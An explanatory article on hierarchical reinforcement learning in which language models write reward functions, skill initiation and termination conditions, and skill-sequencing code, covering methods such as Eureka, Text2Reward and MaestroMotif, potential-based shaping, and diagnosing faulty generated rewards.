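# Reward functions, skill conditions and skill-sequencing code written by language models in hierarchical reinforcement learning

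## Hierarchical reinforcement learning and the parts that can be written as code

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment so as to collect as much reward as possible. Time runs in steps. At step t the agent receives the state Sₜ, a description of its situation, and takes an action Aₜ. The environment then returns a number, the reward Rₜ₊₁, and the next state Sₜ₊₁. The agent's rule for acting is its policy, written π, which gives for each state a probability for every available action. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones weighted down:

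Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives on the hundredth step adds about 0.37 to the return, and the same reward on the thousandth step adds less than 0.0001. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common training algorithm, runs the current policy for a while, adjusts the weights of its neural network to make actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and limits how far a single update can move the policy.

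Long tasks are hard for reinforcement learning. If the environment gives a reward only when the task is complete (a sparse reward), an agent that starts with random actions may never receive one. When it does, the algorithm still has to work out which of several thousand earlier actions led to it.

Work on generated code repeatedly uses three test environments with this difficulty. NetHack is a 1987 dungeon game drawn in text characters. The player must descend through more than 50 randomly generated levels, fetch an amulet, escape with it and offer it to a god. Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020) turned the game into a testbed with 93 actions in *The NetHack Learning Environment*, and they say that successful expert games last tens of thousands of turns.

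Craftax is a two-dimensional, Minecraft-style survival game with NetHack-like dungeons underneath. It has nine floors, 43 actions and 65 achievements, and the agent gets a reward the first time it reaches each achievement in an episode. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (*Craftax*, 2024) wrote it to run entirely on a graphics card, so a billion steps of training take about an hour on one card.

MiniGrid is a library of small grid worlds with doors, keys and boxes. *Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes it as deliberately minimal. In its DoorKey task, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a green square. The Farama Foundation's documentation page, *Door Key*, describes the task as difficult for classical algorithms because the reward is sparse.

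### Skills and call-and-return control

Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits the policy into two levels. The lower level consists of skills, which are behaviours that last many steps, such as fetching the key. The upper level is a rule that chooses which skill to run. The standard definition of a skill comes from *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999), which calls a skill an option and defines it as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩. (Markov decision process, or MDP, is the formal name for the loop of states, actions and rewards above.) I is the set of states in which the skill may start, and the function that tests whether the current state is in I is called the initiation function. π is the skill policy, which picks the primitive actions, the smallest ones the environment accepts, while the skill is running. β is the termination function, which gives the probability that the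 skill stops in each state. When β is written as code, it usually returns yes or no.

One example is a skill called open-the-door. Its policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it. Its termination function detects when the door is open, and its initiation function lets the skill start only in states where there is a door. The initiation and termination conditions also reduce how much has to be learned. If a robot's docking skill can start only when the battery charger is in sight, and stops when the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger, it needs no policy for places where the charger is out of sight.

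A test on the current state alone cannot count steps, so it cannot implement a rule such as "give up after 200 steps". Sutton and colleagues therefore allow a wider class of skills, whose decisions may depend on everything since the skill began. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes an alternative that needs no step counter. Instead of setting a limit of H steps, the skill can stop with probability 1/H at every step, which gives the same average duration. A skill with no time limit keeps control until the episode ends if its termination function never fires.

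Control moves between the two levels in a cycle known as call-and-return. The sequencing rule reads the state and picks one skill from those whose initiation functions return true. From then on the skill policy chooses every primitive action. After each step the termination function checks the new state, and once it returns true the sequencing rule picks again. Seen from the upper level, a skill that ran for k steps is a single decision with the reward

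r = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹Rₜ₊ₖ

If the upper level is itself learned, ordinary methods carry over with small changes. Q-learning, for instance, keeps an estimate Q(s, o) of the return from starting skill o in state s, and when the skill stops in state s′ it makes the correction

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [ r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) ]

where α is a step size and the maximum runs over the skills o′ available in s′. If the upper level is a program, this learning drops out altogether and only the skill policies train.

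A weakness of call-and-return is that the agent cannot switch skills until the current one ends. One remedy is to interrupt a skill whenever the estimated value of continuing it falls below the value of choosing again. Sutton and colleagues proved that this never makes the agent worse off if the set of skills is fixed. The guarantee does not extend to skills that are still being learned. The survey by Klissarov and colleagues notes that an agent that can interrupt these skills freely may learn to stop each one after a single step, which eliminates the hierarchy.

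### What hierarchy buys and what it costs

The clearest demonstration is still a toy problem from Sutton and colleagues, a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. Each move goes in the intended direction two times out of three. They gave the agent eight ready-made skills, two per room, each of which walks to one of that room's exits. They planned a route by value iteration, which repeatedly recomputes each cell's value from the values of the cells it can lead to. With primitive actions, accurate values spread outwards from the goal by one cell per round, so after two rounds most of the grid still had a value of zero. With the hallway skills, the neighbouring rooms had accurate values after one round and the whole grid after two. Agents learning by trial and error also reached the goal much sooner with the hallway skills, even in their first episode.

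That goal was in a hallway, where the skills end. When the experimenters moved it to the middle of a room, planning with only the hallway skills could not solve the task, because no skill ends there. An agent that learned with only those skills reached the goal only by chance, on its way from one hallway to another, so it did worse in the long run than agents that also had primitive actions. Giving the agent both kinds of action fixed this, but it then had more actions to choose from.

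Skills bring similar benefits in larger problems. They can reduce a sequence of hundreds of primitive steps to a handful of decisions, which makes it easier to trace a reward back to its cause. Exploration improves because an agent that commits to "go down the stairs" gets further than one that picks a random action at each step. A skill learned for one task can also serve in another. The survey by Klissarov and colleagues also describes drawbacks. Some optimal policy always exists in primitive actions alone, so confining the agent to skills can lower the best score it could reach in principle but never raise it. The survey's example is a door-opening skill that meets a stuck door. Discovering a good hierarchy can also take more data and computation than solving the task without one, which is worthwhile only if the agent reuses the skills often enough.

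Someone or something therefore has to design the skills. Learning every part of them is difficult because the parts depend on one another. The survey describes a vicious circle that Bagaria and colleagues identified in 2023 in learned initiation functions. When a half-trained skill fails from some state, the initiation function rules that state out, so the skill gets no more practice there and never improves. Over time, the set of permitted starting states shrinks. A condition that a programmer fixes in advance avoids this problem, but it can be wrong from the start, and training will not correct it.

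Researchers have written the upper level by hand for decades. In the hierarchies of abstract machines that Ronald Parr and Stuart Russell introduced in 1997, the designer writes an incomplete program as a set of finite-state machines. Each state executes an action, calls another machine, stops and returns control, or lets the agent choose what to do next. The agent learns only what to do at these choice points. For example, the designer might specify that the agent carries whatever it picks up to the door, but let it learn which object to pick up. Learning then finds the best policy that the program permits, which may be worse than the best possible policy.

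Policy sketches (Jacob Andreas, Dan Klein and Sergey Levine, 2017) required less human input. A person labels each task with a list of named subtasks, and the agent learns one policy per name. Program-guided agents (Shao-Hua Sun, Te-Lin Wu and Joseph Lim, 2020) required a full program with branches and loops, and a learned policy carries out its individual steps. In all of these systems, a person who understood the task had to supply the structure.

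### Which parts a language model can write

A language model can take over much of that work, given a description of the task in English. It can write the reward code that scores each step while a skill trains, the initiation and termination functions, and the sequencing code that picks the next skill. For DoorKey, a minimal version of all of these might look like this:

```python
def can_start_fetch_key(s):         # initiation function
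    return s.key_visible and not s.has_key

def must_stop_fetch_key(s):         # termination function
    return s.has_key

def reward_fetch_key(s, s_next):    # reward code
    return 1.0 if s_next.has_key and not s.has_key else 0.0

def next_skill(s):                  # sequencing code
    if s.door_locked and not s.has_key:
        return "fetch_key"
    if s.door_locked:
        return "open_door"
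    return "reach_goal"
```

Each function is simple, but together they contain a bug. The DoorKey agent sees only a seven-by-seven window of cells. If the key is outside that window, the sequencing code selects fetch_key but the initiation function doesn't allow it to start, so no skill runs, even though each of the two functions is defensible on its own. A programmer would add a skill for searching the room, or remove the visibility test and let fetch_key learn to search. Another weakness is that the reward code gives no reward until the agent holds the key. The usual fix is reward shaping, which adds reward for intermediate progress.

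Mistakes in some pieces also take more work to fix than mistakes in others. Once the skills are trained, the sequencing code can be replaced at any time without changing the skill policies. Changing a reward function means training the skill again. Conditions fall in between, because they can also be changed after training, but a skill may fail if the new conditions let it start in situations it wasn't trained on.

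All this code depends on a symbolic state, a description of the environment in named quantities such as `has_key`. NetHack, Craftax and MiniGrid can all provide the data for one, but a camera image does not, and the survey by Klissarov and colleagues considers this the main limitation of rewards written as code. Such rewards need no further calls to the language model during training and no separate reward network. The alternative is a preference-trained reward, for which the language model compares pairs of observations and picks the one that better fits the description of the skill. A neural network then learns to assign scores that match those choices.

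Most of these systems leave only the skill policy to reinforcement learning. One exception is Voyager, a Minecraft agent from 2023, in which a language model writes the behaviour as code. That code relies on an existing programming interface to handle low-level movement.

*MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff et al., 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) combines most of these pieces in one system for NetHack and serves as a running example here. A human designer describes five skills in plain language. The Discoverer explores the current dungeon level, fights and collects items; the Descender and the Ascender look for the stairs down and up; the Merchant deals with shopkeepers; and the Worshipper uses altars to check whether items are cursed. The system is then built in four phases. First, a language model (Llama 3.1 70B) judges pairs of game observations against each description, and its judgments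 are used to train one reward function per skill. Second, a larger model (Llama 3.1 405B) writes the initiation and termination functions in Python. Third, the same larger model writes sequencing code for use during training, based on the designer's outline of how the skills should alternate. Fourth, PPO trains the skill policies under call-and-return control, each on its own reward. MaestroMotif's rewards are therefore trained networks, while its conditions and sequencing are code. The survey, which shares several authors with the paper, suggests that code was possibly the simpler and less resource-intensive choice for the conditions. For a new task, the larger model writes only new sequencing code and the system reuses the skills unchanged, whereas the competing methods that learn each task separately needed several GPU-days of training per task.

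## Writing a reward function for a skill

A skill policy learns to do whatever its reward function pays for. To get a language model to write something more helpful than the sparse DoorKey reward, a designer usually goes through these steps:

1. Describe the skill in a sentence or two, such as "walk to the key and pick it up".
2. Show the model what the code can read. This can be a list of the variables in the symbolic state, with their types and meanings, or the source code of the environment with any existing reward removed.
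3. Ask for a function with fixed inputs and outputs. The prompt in *MLREF* (2026), a method for reusing reward modules, gives the model the role of a reward engineer, shows it the function's signature and requires code that a particular compiler accepts.
4. Run the function on some sample states. If it crashes, give the error message to the model and ask again.
5. Train the skill policy on the function with an algorithm such as PPO.
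6. Report the results to the model and ask for a better version. The report may contain success rates, figures from the training run or a person's comments on a video.

One-shot generation ends with the first trained policy. Refinement repeats the writing, checking and training until the results are good enough or the budget runs out.

According to *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, a generated reward has to compile, run and match the original intent. A test run catches only the crashes. The following function for fetching the key runs without errors and looks sensible:

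```python
def reward_fetch_key(s, s_next):
    if s_next.has_key:                  # sparse part
        return 1.0
    steps_away = (abs(s_next.agent_x - s_next.key_x)
                  + abs(s_next.agent_y - s_next.key_y))
    return 0.1 / (1 + steps_away)       # distance-based part
```

The distance-based part gives the agent feedback at every step, since the reward grows as the agent gets closer to the key. But an agent standing next to the key earns 0.05 per step. With γ = 0.99, waiting there for a hundred steps earns a discounted reward of about 3.2, while picking up the key earns 1 and ends the skill. The best policy under this reward is therefore to stand beside the key for as long as possible without picking it up.

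### Templates, descriptions and source code

The earliest of the main designs left the language model little room for mistakes of this kind. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, fixed the form of the reward in advance and let GPT-4 choose the numbers in it. Their reward is a weighted sum of penalties:

R(s, a) = −Σᵢ wᵢ · nᵢ( rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ) )

Each term rᵢ measures how far some quantity is from its target ψᵢ. The function nᵢ turns that gap into a non-negative penalty, and wᵢ is the penalty's weight. If a robot should raise its body to a certain height, for example, the term is the current height minus the target height. In one call, GPT-4 describes the desired motion by filling in a template in plain English. In another, it turns that description into code that sets the targets and weights.

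The test had 17 tasks, nine for a simulated four-legged robot and eight for a simulated arm with a five-fingered hand. For each task, GPT-4 wrote ten reward functions, and the experimenters ran each one 50 times. The system solved 90% of the tasks, compared with 50% for Code-as-Policies, in which the model writes programs that call ready-made movements. Without the English description, GPT-4 often wrote code for "open the drawer" that rewarded an open drawer but not moving the hand to the handle.

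Yu and colleagues used a planner instead of reinforcement learning to carry out the motion. At every step, the planner worked out the best next actions in a simulator, so a new reward took effect at once and a user could correct the robot in conversation. In one demonstration, four instructions were enough to get the four-legged robot to stand up and moonwalk. The method was less flexible because somebody had to write a template for each type of robot body, and the rewards could not change over time. A function could not, for example, first reward reaching for an object and later reward lifting it.

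*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) dropped the templates and had GPT-4 write the entire function. The prompt described each environment as a few short Python classes, with comments explaining what each variable means. It also listed useful helper functions and, in some experiments, included a verified reward function for a similar task. Returning error messages to the model reduced the share of functions that failed to run from 10% to almost zero.

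Free-form code can contain if-statements, so a reward function can have separate stages, such as approaching a cube, grasping it and lifting it. GPT-4 separated the stages more clearly when the prompt contained an example. Without one, it tended to add up the terms for all the stages at once, and policies trained with such code generally did worse. But a poorly matched example could do harm. For one door-opening task, GPT-4 was given an example and wrote a function with no term for the door's movement.

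Xie and colleagues compared their generated reward code with expert-written rewards on 17 tasks for simulated robot arms. On 13 of them, the generated code did about as well or better in success rate and learning speed. An adapted version of the method of Yu and colleagues worked on only two of the tasks in one of the two benchmarks, partly because it could not handle objects with complicated surfaces, such as chairs. Xie and colleagues also invented six tasks, such as a backflip, for a one-legged hopping robot and a four-legged robot. Success rates ranged from 94% to 100%, but there were no expert rewards for comparison, and the researchers judged success by watching videos.

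Generated reward functions that beat the expert's did not always teach the same behavior. For one door task, the generated function left out the expert's last stage, steadying the door. This made the task easier to learn, and the robot finished it in a slightly different way.

After each training run, a user could watch a video of the robot and write a comment for the next prompt. On a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100% when the first reward function came from a prompt with an example. The gain was smaller when the first function was weak. The researchers wrote the comments themselves, but looked only at the videos and learning curves, not the code.

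*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) automated both the description and the feedback. A script extracts the parts of the environment's source code that define its state and actions, and GPT-4 reads these directly, with no templates or examples. It then writes 16 reward functions independently. Even if half of all such functions crashed, the chance that all 16 would crash is 1 in 65,536. Each function that runs is used to train its own policy, and a separate fitness score measures how well that policy does the actual task. The best function goes into the next prompt, and GPT-4 writes 16 variations on it. Each run has five rounds, and each task had five runs, for a total of 400 reward functions per task.

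The prompt for each new round also gives GPT-4 a summary called reward reflection, which lists the fitness score and the value of each reward component at intervals during training. Every function therefore has to return its components separately, for instance one for rotation and one for distance. The fitness score alone would show that a reward works badly but not which part is at fault. Without the component values, the average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%. Two rounds of 16 functions, with feedback between them, also did better than 32 functions written without feedback.

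One published example rewards a robot hand for turning an object to a target position. The first draft adds the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, so the reward rises as the hand moves away. A revision replaces this with a term that is highest when the fingertip touches the object. Another revision adds a penalty for spinning the object too fast, but this penalty is largest just above the speed limit and almost zero at high speeds. The search keeps whatever raises the fitness score, even if part of the code does the opposite of what its name suggests.

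Eureka's rewards matched or beat those written by the tasks' designers on 24 of 29 tasks. These were all nine tasks from one benchmark and 15 of the 20 tasks for a pair of robot hands. The average improvement over the human rewards was 52% on a normalised scale. A version of Yu and colleagues' templates did much worse on the harder tasks, even though its building blocks came from the human rewards.

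Eureka had an advantage in this comparison because it picked the best of many candidates using the same score that later served for the evaluation, while the human entry was a single function. The human rewards also had an advantage, because the settings of the training algorithm had been tuned to suit them. The results are good evidence that search with feedback works and weaker evidence that one-shot generation does, because Eureka's rewards were on average worse than the human ones at first and overtook them only after several rounds.

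A good reward function was not always enough. Ma and colleagues also trained a robot hand to spin a pen, but a policy that practised spinning from the start could not complete a single turn. They succeeded by first training the hand to turn the pen to random positions, then training it further, with the same reward function, on the sequence of positions that makes up a spin.

To use Eureka for a skill, a designer needs a fitness score for that skill. For fetching a key, an obvious score is the share of attempts that end with the key in hand, but "explore the level and stay alive" has no obvious score. Ma and colleagues suggest replacing the automatic report with human comments in such cases. They did this for a simulated humanoid learning to run. Most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred the humanoid trained this way to the best one trained with automatic reports, although it ran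 a little slower.

### Cheaper and more specific feedback

Each of Eureka's 400 candidates needs its own training run. This was practical because the simulator runs on graphics cards, which can speed up learning up to a thousandfold. Xie and colleagues report training times of about half an hour per policy on the faster of two benchmarks and up to ten hours on the slower one. At half an hour each, 400 runs would take more than eight days on one machine. A search on this scale is impractical in NetHack, where training on a single task can take several GPU-days. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises Eureka for redundant iterations and for the resources its evaluations require.

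Learning more from each failure can reduce the number of runs needed. *Auto MC-Reward* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) divides the design of reward functions for Minecraft tasks among three modules, all based on language models. The Reward Designer writes the function, the Reward Critic reviews it, and the Trajectory Analyzer examines records of failed attempts and suggests changes. In one case, the agent died in lava while looking for diamonds. The Analyzer proposed a penalty for encountering lava, the Designer added it, and the retrained agent turned away from the lava. A table of component values could not have shown that lava was the cause, because the original function had no component for it.

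CARD (2025) reduces the number of training runs. Its first version appeared as *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024). A Coder writes the reward function, and an Evaluator tests it with a procedure called Trajectory Preference Evaluation, which does not need a new training run in every round. The method needs no human feedback. The key example shows how a designer can use recorded attempts to find a bad reward without any training. Suppose the agent picks up the key in one recording and stands beside it for a hundred steps in another. The function above gives the second recording a higher total, so it must be wrong. Scoring both recordings takes a fraction of a second, but the check works only if the recordings include a failure that the function scores wrongly. Recordings of agents that never got near the key would not have exposed the problem.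 A related method called PROF, which the survey also covers, writes rewards for training on recorded data alone.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

There is also a way to write the distance-based part so that waiting beside the key never pays. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to the form of the added reward and showed which form is safe. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number for each state that says how promising it is. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then

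F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

so the agent earns reward for improving its position and loses it again when it slips back. Over a skill that lasts n steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of all states between the first and the last cancel when the shaping rewards are summed. If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever the skill ends, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the skill started. The agent's actions can't change this total, so the policy that was best for the sparse reward is still the best one. In the proof, shaping lowers the optimal Q-value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), which leaves their order unchanged.

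The designer can repair the reward for fetching the key by using the old distance bonus, 0.1 / (1 + steps_away), as the potential and setting it to zero once the agent has the key. Moving from three steps away to two then adds about 0.008 to the reward, and moving back subtracts slightly more. Waiting beside the key reduces the reward by 0.0005 per step. The agent still gets guidance at every step, but it can no longer accumulate reward by waiting.

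It is easy to forget to set the potential to zero when a skill ends. This matters because a skill can stop in many different states, for example when a time limit runs out. If the potential is not zero there, γⁿΦ(sₙ) remains in the sum and rewards the agent for stopping in some states rather than others.

Language models usually write a different kind of bonus. The distance terms in the Eureka examples reward the agent at every step for being in a good state, so nothing cancels and the total depends on how long the agent stays there. This is harmless if the task is to hold an object in position until time runs out, but it can do a lot of harm to a skill that ends when it succeeds. Rewarding each reduction in distance is close to the safe form but matches it exactly only when γ = 1. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that no other form of added reward is safe in every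 environment. A particular bonus may still be harmless, but showing that takes extra knowledge about the environment. Some terms, such as a penalty for an unsafe way of running, should change the best policy, so they belong in the main reward, not the potential.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, build the safe form, potential-based shaping, into their method. They prompt GPT-4o for a measure of progress instead of a reward. The model splits the task into subtasks such as "move to object" and "grasp object", then writes one function that identifies the robot's current subtask from the state and another that measures progress on the whole task. The system uses this progress as the potential Φ and adds a fixed bonus for success. The policy also takes the current subtask's name as an input. GPT-4o writes all the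 code in a single exchange, with no search afterwards.

This method learned faster and succeeded more often than Text2Reward on nearly all of 15 robot-arm tasks, each run with five seeds. Its success rate was close to 100% on two of the hardest tasks, where the other methods stayed below 15%. Zhang and colleagues also tried using progress itself as the reward at every step. The success rate rose at first and then fell, while the total reward kept rising. The policy was learning to collect reward without finishing the task, like the agent beside the key.

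Under the theorem, shaping doesn't change the best policy, but the agent may still fail to find it. Zhang and colleagues print a sample of the generated code for picking up an object and putting it down somewhere else. In this code, progress rises from 0 to nearly 3 over the first three subtasks, then drops to 1 for the last. An agent trained on it would get a shaping reward of almost −2 when it brought the object to the goal. The theorem still holds, because Φ can be any function of the state, but such a penalty could slow learning. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, for Q-learning, shaping has the same effect as adding Φ to the starting Q-values. A good potential therefore gives the agent a head start, while a bad one gives it wrong initial estimates that it has to correct.

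### Rewards trained on a language model's preferences

All of these methods assume that the model can express the goal as a formula, but for some skills good behaviour is easier to recognise than to define. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to NetHack, a game that prints a short message on 10% to 20% of its screens, for instance when the player kills a monster or walks into a wall. The researchers recorded about 10,000 games by agents at different stages of training and showed pairs of messages to Llama 2 70B. The model first summarised its knowledge of the game and then chose the better message, or neither.

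The reward network r learns from these choices through the Bradley–Terry model, which turns its scores for two observations into the probability that the language model prefers the first:

P(o₁ ≻ o₂) = exp(r(o₁)) / [exp(r(o₁)) + exp(r(o₂))]

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the language model's choices as probable as possible. If the language model chose neither message, training pulls the two scores together. Once the network is ready, the agent trains without the language model.

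The raw scores need processing before an agent can train on them. Motif sets every score below a threshold to zero, because small differences are mostly noise. It also divides the reward for a message by a power of the number of times the message has already appeared in the same game. This reduces the reward for triggering the same message repeatedly, but it is not potential-based shaping and isn't guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

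An agent trained only on this reward got a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. It fought more monsters and lived longer, while the other agent hurried down into dangerous levels. In a task that required reaching the third or fourth dungeon level, Motif made significant progress, while agents trained on the sparse reward alone never succeeded. When Klissarov and colleagues combined the two rewards, the agent found a character called the Oracle, a still harder task, about 30% of the time. But they also found that adding a task reward to a preference-trained reward that produces good behaviour on its own can lead to behaviour that neither was meant to encourage.

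Motif has one reward for playing well in general, but MaestroMotif needed a separate reward for each of five skills. Klissarov and colleagues therefore added a description of the skill to the question in the prompt. The Descender's prompt defines progress as going down and treats staying on the same level as bad. The Discoverer's prompt instructs the model to reject any change of level. The same pair of observations can therefore get opposite answers for different skills.

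Messages alone did not provide enough information. A message about a fight, for example, does not show whether the player has just gone up or down. So the researchers added the dungeon level and the player's experience level to each observation, along with how these figures had changed over the last 100 steps. Without the player statistics, performance dropped to almost 30% of its full value. Leaving out only the changes had a similar effect. The changes matter because a hungry player may have been full or close to fainting a moment ago, and these cases call for different judgments.

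The processing is also stricter than in Motif. Only the top 15% of scores count for most skills, and only the top 5% for the Discoverer. The system divides the reward for something by the cube of the number of times it has appeared in the last 20 steps, so a third appearance in that window earns 1/27 of the original reward. The 20-step window also suits environments where it would be hard to keep count over a whole game.

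The better method depends mostly on what the environment provides. Reward code needs variables it can read. Simulators usually provide these, and for real robots, Yu and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both estimated object positions from camera images. If the variables exist and success is easy to define, as it is for fetching a key, code is the simpler choice. It needs no recorded games, and a person can read it to find any line that rewards the wrong thing.

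A preference-trained reward suits vaguer goals, such as being adventurous without leaving the level, but it needs text that describes what happened, so a grid world without event messages would need captions first. The training recordings must also cover the situations the skill is meant for, although they do not have to include the player's actions or any rewards. MaestroMotif added recordings of human games because they contain a wider range of events than the games of trained agents, and it performed worse without them. If no recorded player visits an altar, the language model has no behaviour there to compare, so the Worshipper's reward cannot be trained to recognise good behaviour at an altar.

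## Finding out why a generated reward fails

A skill policy may perform badly after training on a generated reward because the reward function is faulty, the training run was unlucky, or the run was too short for a hard task. We can't identify the cause from the success rate alone. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) treat this as a debugging problem. They sorted the faults in generated functions into types, wrote simple tests for signs of each type in a short training run, and gave the results to the language model to help it correct its code. They also ran an unusual number of checks on their own method, and several of the results weaken the case for it.

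The study covers 13 environments: nine MiniGrid tasks, two tasks in which a simulated robot arm reaches for a target, and two in which a simulated body runs or hops. PPO trained every policy, for 3,000 episodes on each MiniGrid task, and most results are averages over ten seeds. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a new reward function for each seed. The function receives the environment's reward and returns the one the agent trains on. It can read the agent's position and what the agent is carrying. It can also store information between steps, so it can reward the agent only the first time it picks up the key.

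The table gives the share of successful episodes among the last 100 of training.

| Task | Sparse reward only | One-shot generation | After refinement | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
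| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

On the other three MiniGrid tasks, no reward got the agent above 8%.

One-shot generation helped most on DoorKey-8×8, where it raised success from 2.3% to 58.3%. The standard deviation across the ten seeds was 47.3 points. Ten success rates with this average can have a standard deviation of at most about 52 points, and they get near that only if almost all of them are close to 0% or 100%. Most of the reward functions must therefore have led the agent to learn either nearly the whole task or nearly nothing.

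The generated rewards lowered success from 64.4% to 38.2% on LavaGap, where the agent has to cross a strip of lava through a gap. They also lowered it on FourRooms and on the small version of DoorKey, which PPO solves without help. A designer should therefore train once on the sparse reward alone before adding anything to it.

### Three kinds of fault

One of the most damaging faults is what Wang and colleagues call reward flooding, where the reward function gives a bonus at every step and the bonuses add up to so much that the reward for finishing hardly matters. Another common fault is misreading the environment, either by mistaking what an action number or a variable means or by using a variable that doesn't exist. More rarely, the shaping bonuses are too small to guide exploration. Weak shaping is hard to recognise because a policy can also fail to learn from a good reward.

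One of the functions for DoorKey-8×8 paid 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles. It collected a lot of reward and reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes. The discounted value of walking forward forever is

0.02 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2

MiniGrid gives a reward of at most 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode. An agent directly in front of the goal can get about 1 by entering it now, or up to 2 by continuing to walk.

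This calculation assumes a discount of γ = 0.99, the value used in the experiments, an episode that never ends and an agent that moves forward at every step. Real episodes have a time limit, but the sum passes 1 after 69 steps and reaches 1.9 after 300. Turning lowers the total more than the time limit does, because an agent that walks in circles has to turn and gets no reward for it. If one action in four is a turn, the total drops to about 1.5. If every other action is a turn, it drops to 1, which is no more than the reward for finishing. However, MiniGrid gives a reward of less than 1 to an agent that took a long time to reach the goal, which makes circling more attractive.

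The same sum gives a quick check for any reward function. A bonus of b per step can outweigh a final reward of R if b / (1 − γ) is greater than R. With a final reward of 1, any repeated bonus above 0.01 is suspect when γ = 0.99, and any above 0.001 is suspect when γ = 0.999.

Potential-based shaping would prevent this fault. Text2Reward and Eureka don't use it, so a bad reward function in either system can change which policy is best, as *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out. One-time bonuses stop the accumulation, but they can also make the agent prefer a different route.

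A flooded reward can also be hard to repair using its own training runs, because the agent stays where the bonus is. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a grid world in which a robot should visit tomato plants, but a faulty reward function also gives it reward for being at a sprinkler. The best policy under that function is to go to the sprinkler and stay there. One repair method kept adjusting the reward only around the sprinkler, because its agent never went anywhere else, and performance did not improve.

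How often a language model misreads the environment depends heavily on the prompt. In MiniGrid, actions 0 and 1 turn the agent and action 2 moves it forward. A reward function that treats these numbers as compass directions runs without an error but rewards the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues wrote a fuller prompt that explained all seven actions and listed every available variable. None of the functions they then evaluated used an invalid action number or an undocumented variable.

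Two studies of other tasks found similar results. *An Automated Reinforcement Learning Reward Design Framework with Large Language Model* (2025) studied trucks that save fuel by driving in convoys. Of 600 functions that GPT-4o wrote from the environment's code, 55 failed to run, 34 of them because of undefined variables. When GPT-4o first had to answer questions about the code, four of 600 functions failed, all because of syntax errors such as a missing bracket. In *Text2Touch* (2025), which studied robot hands with a sense of touch, the environment had more than 70 variables. Listing all their names and types in the function's signature greatly reduced the number of failures.

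Both studies count code that fails to run, but not functions that run and reward the wrong thing. In the truck study, for example, GPT-4o was instructed in the prompt for one scenario to ignore delays, but the best of its first functions still contained a term for time.

### Diagnosis from short training runs

The refinement loop of Wang and colleagues starts with a probe, a training run of only 500 episodes on the new function. If the policy succeeds in at least 95% of episodes, the loop ends. Otherwise a script compares the mean reward per episode and the success rate with fixed thresholds:

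- A mean reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20% triggers a warning of reward hacking, the sign of flooding.
- A mean reward below 0.1 with a success rate below 10% triggers a warning that the shaping is too weak.
- A success rate between 10% and 70% that has risen by less than five points triggers a warning of a plateau, but only after more than 1,000 episodes.

The model then receives its old code, the figures from the probe, any warnings and a fixed list of common mistakes, and writes a revision. After at most three revisions, PPO trains a new policy from scratch for the full 3,000 episodes. The whole procedure uses up to four calls to the language model and 4,500 episodes.

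These rules leave gaps. The plateau warning can never appear after a 500-episode probe. A function with a mean reward of 0.3 and a success rate of 15% triggers no warning. If the loop uses all three revisions, the last one goes into full training without a probe.

The paper follows one DoorKey-8×8 run. The first reward function paid one-time bonuses of 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door, plus 0.01 for every step spent holding the key. By the calculation above, the per-step bonus could add up to as much as the reward for finishing. The policy succeeded in 29% of its probe episodes. Claude Haiku removed the per-step bonus and added a reward for getting further to the right than before, which raised success in the next probe to 67%. It then raised the one-time bonuses to 0.5 and added more rewards for exploring, and the success rate rose to 78%. The final revision removed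 the exploration rewards and added a penalty for long periods without movement. After full training, the agent succeeded 99% of the time.

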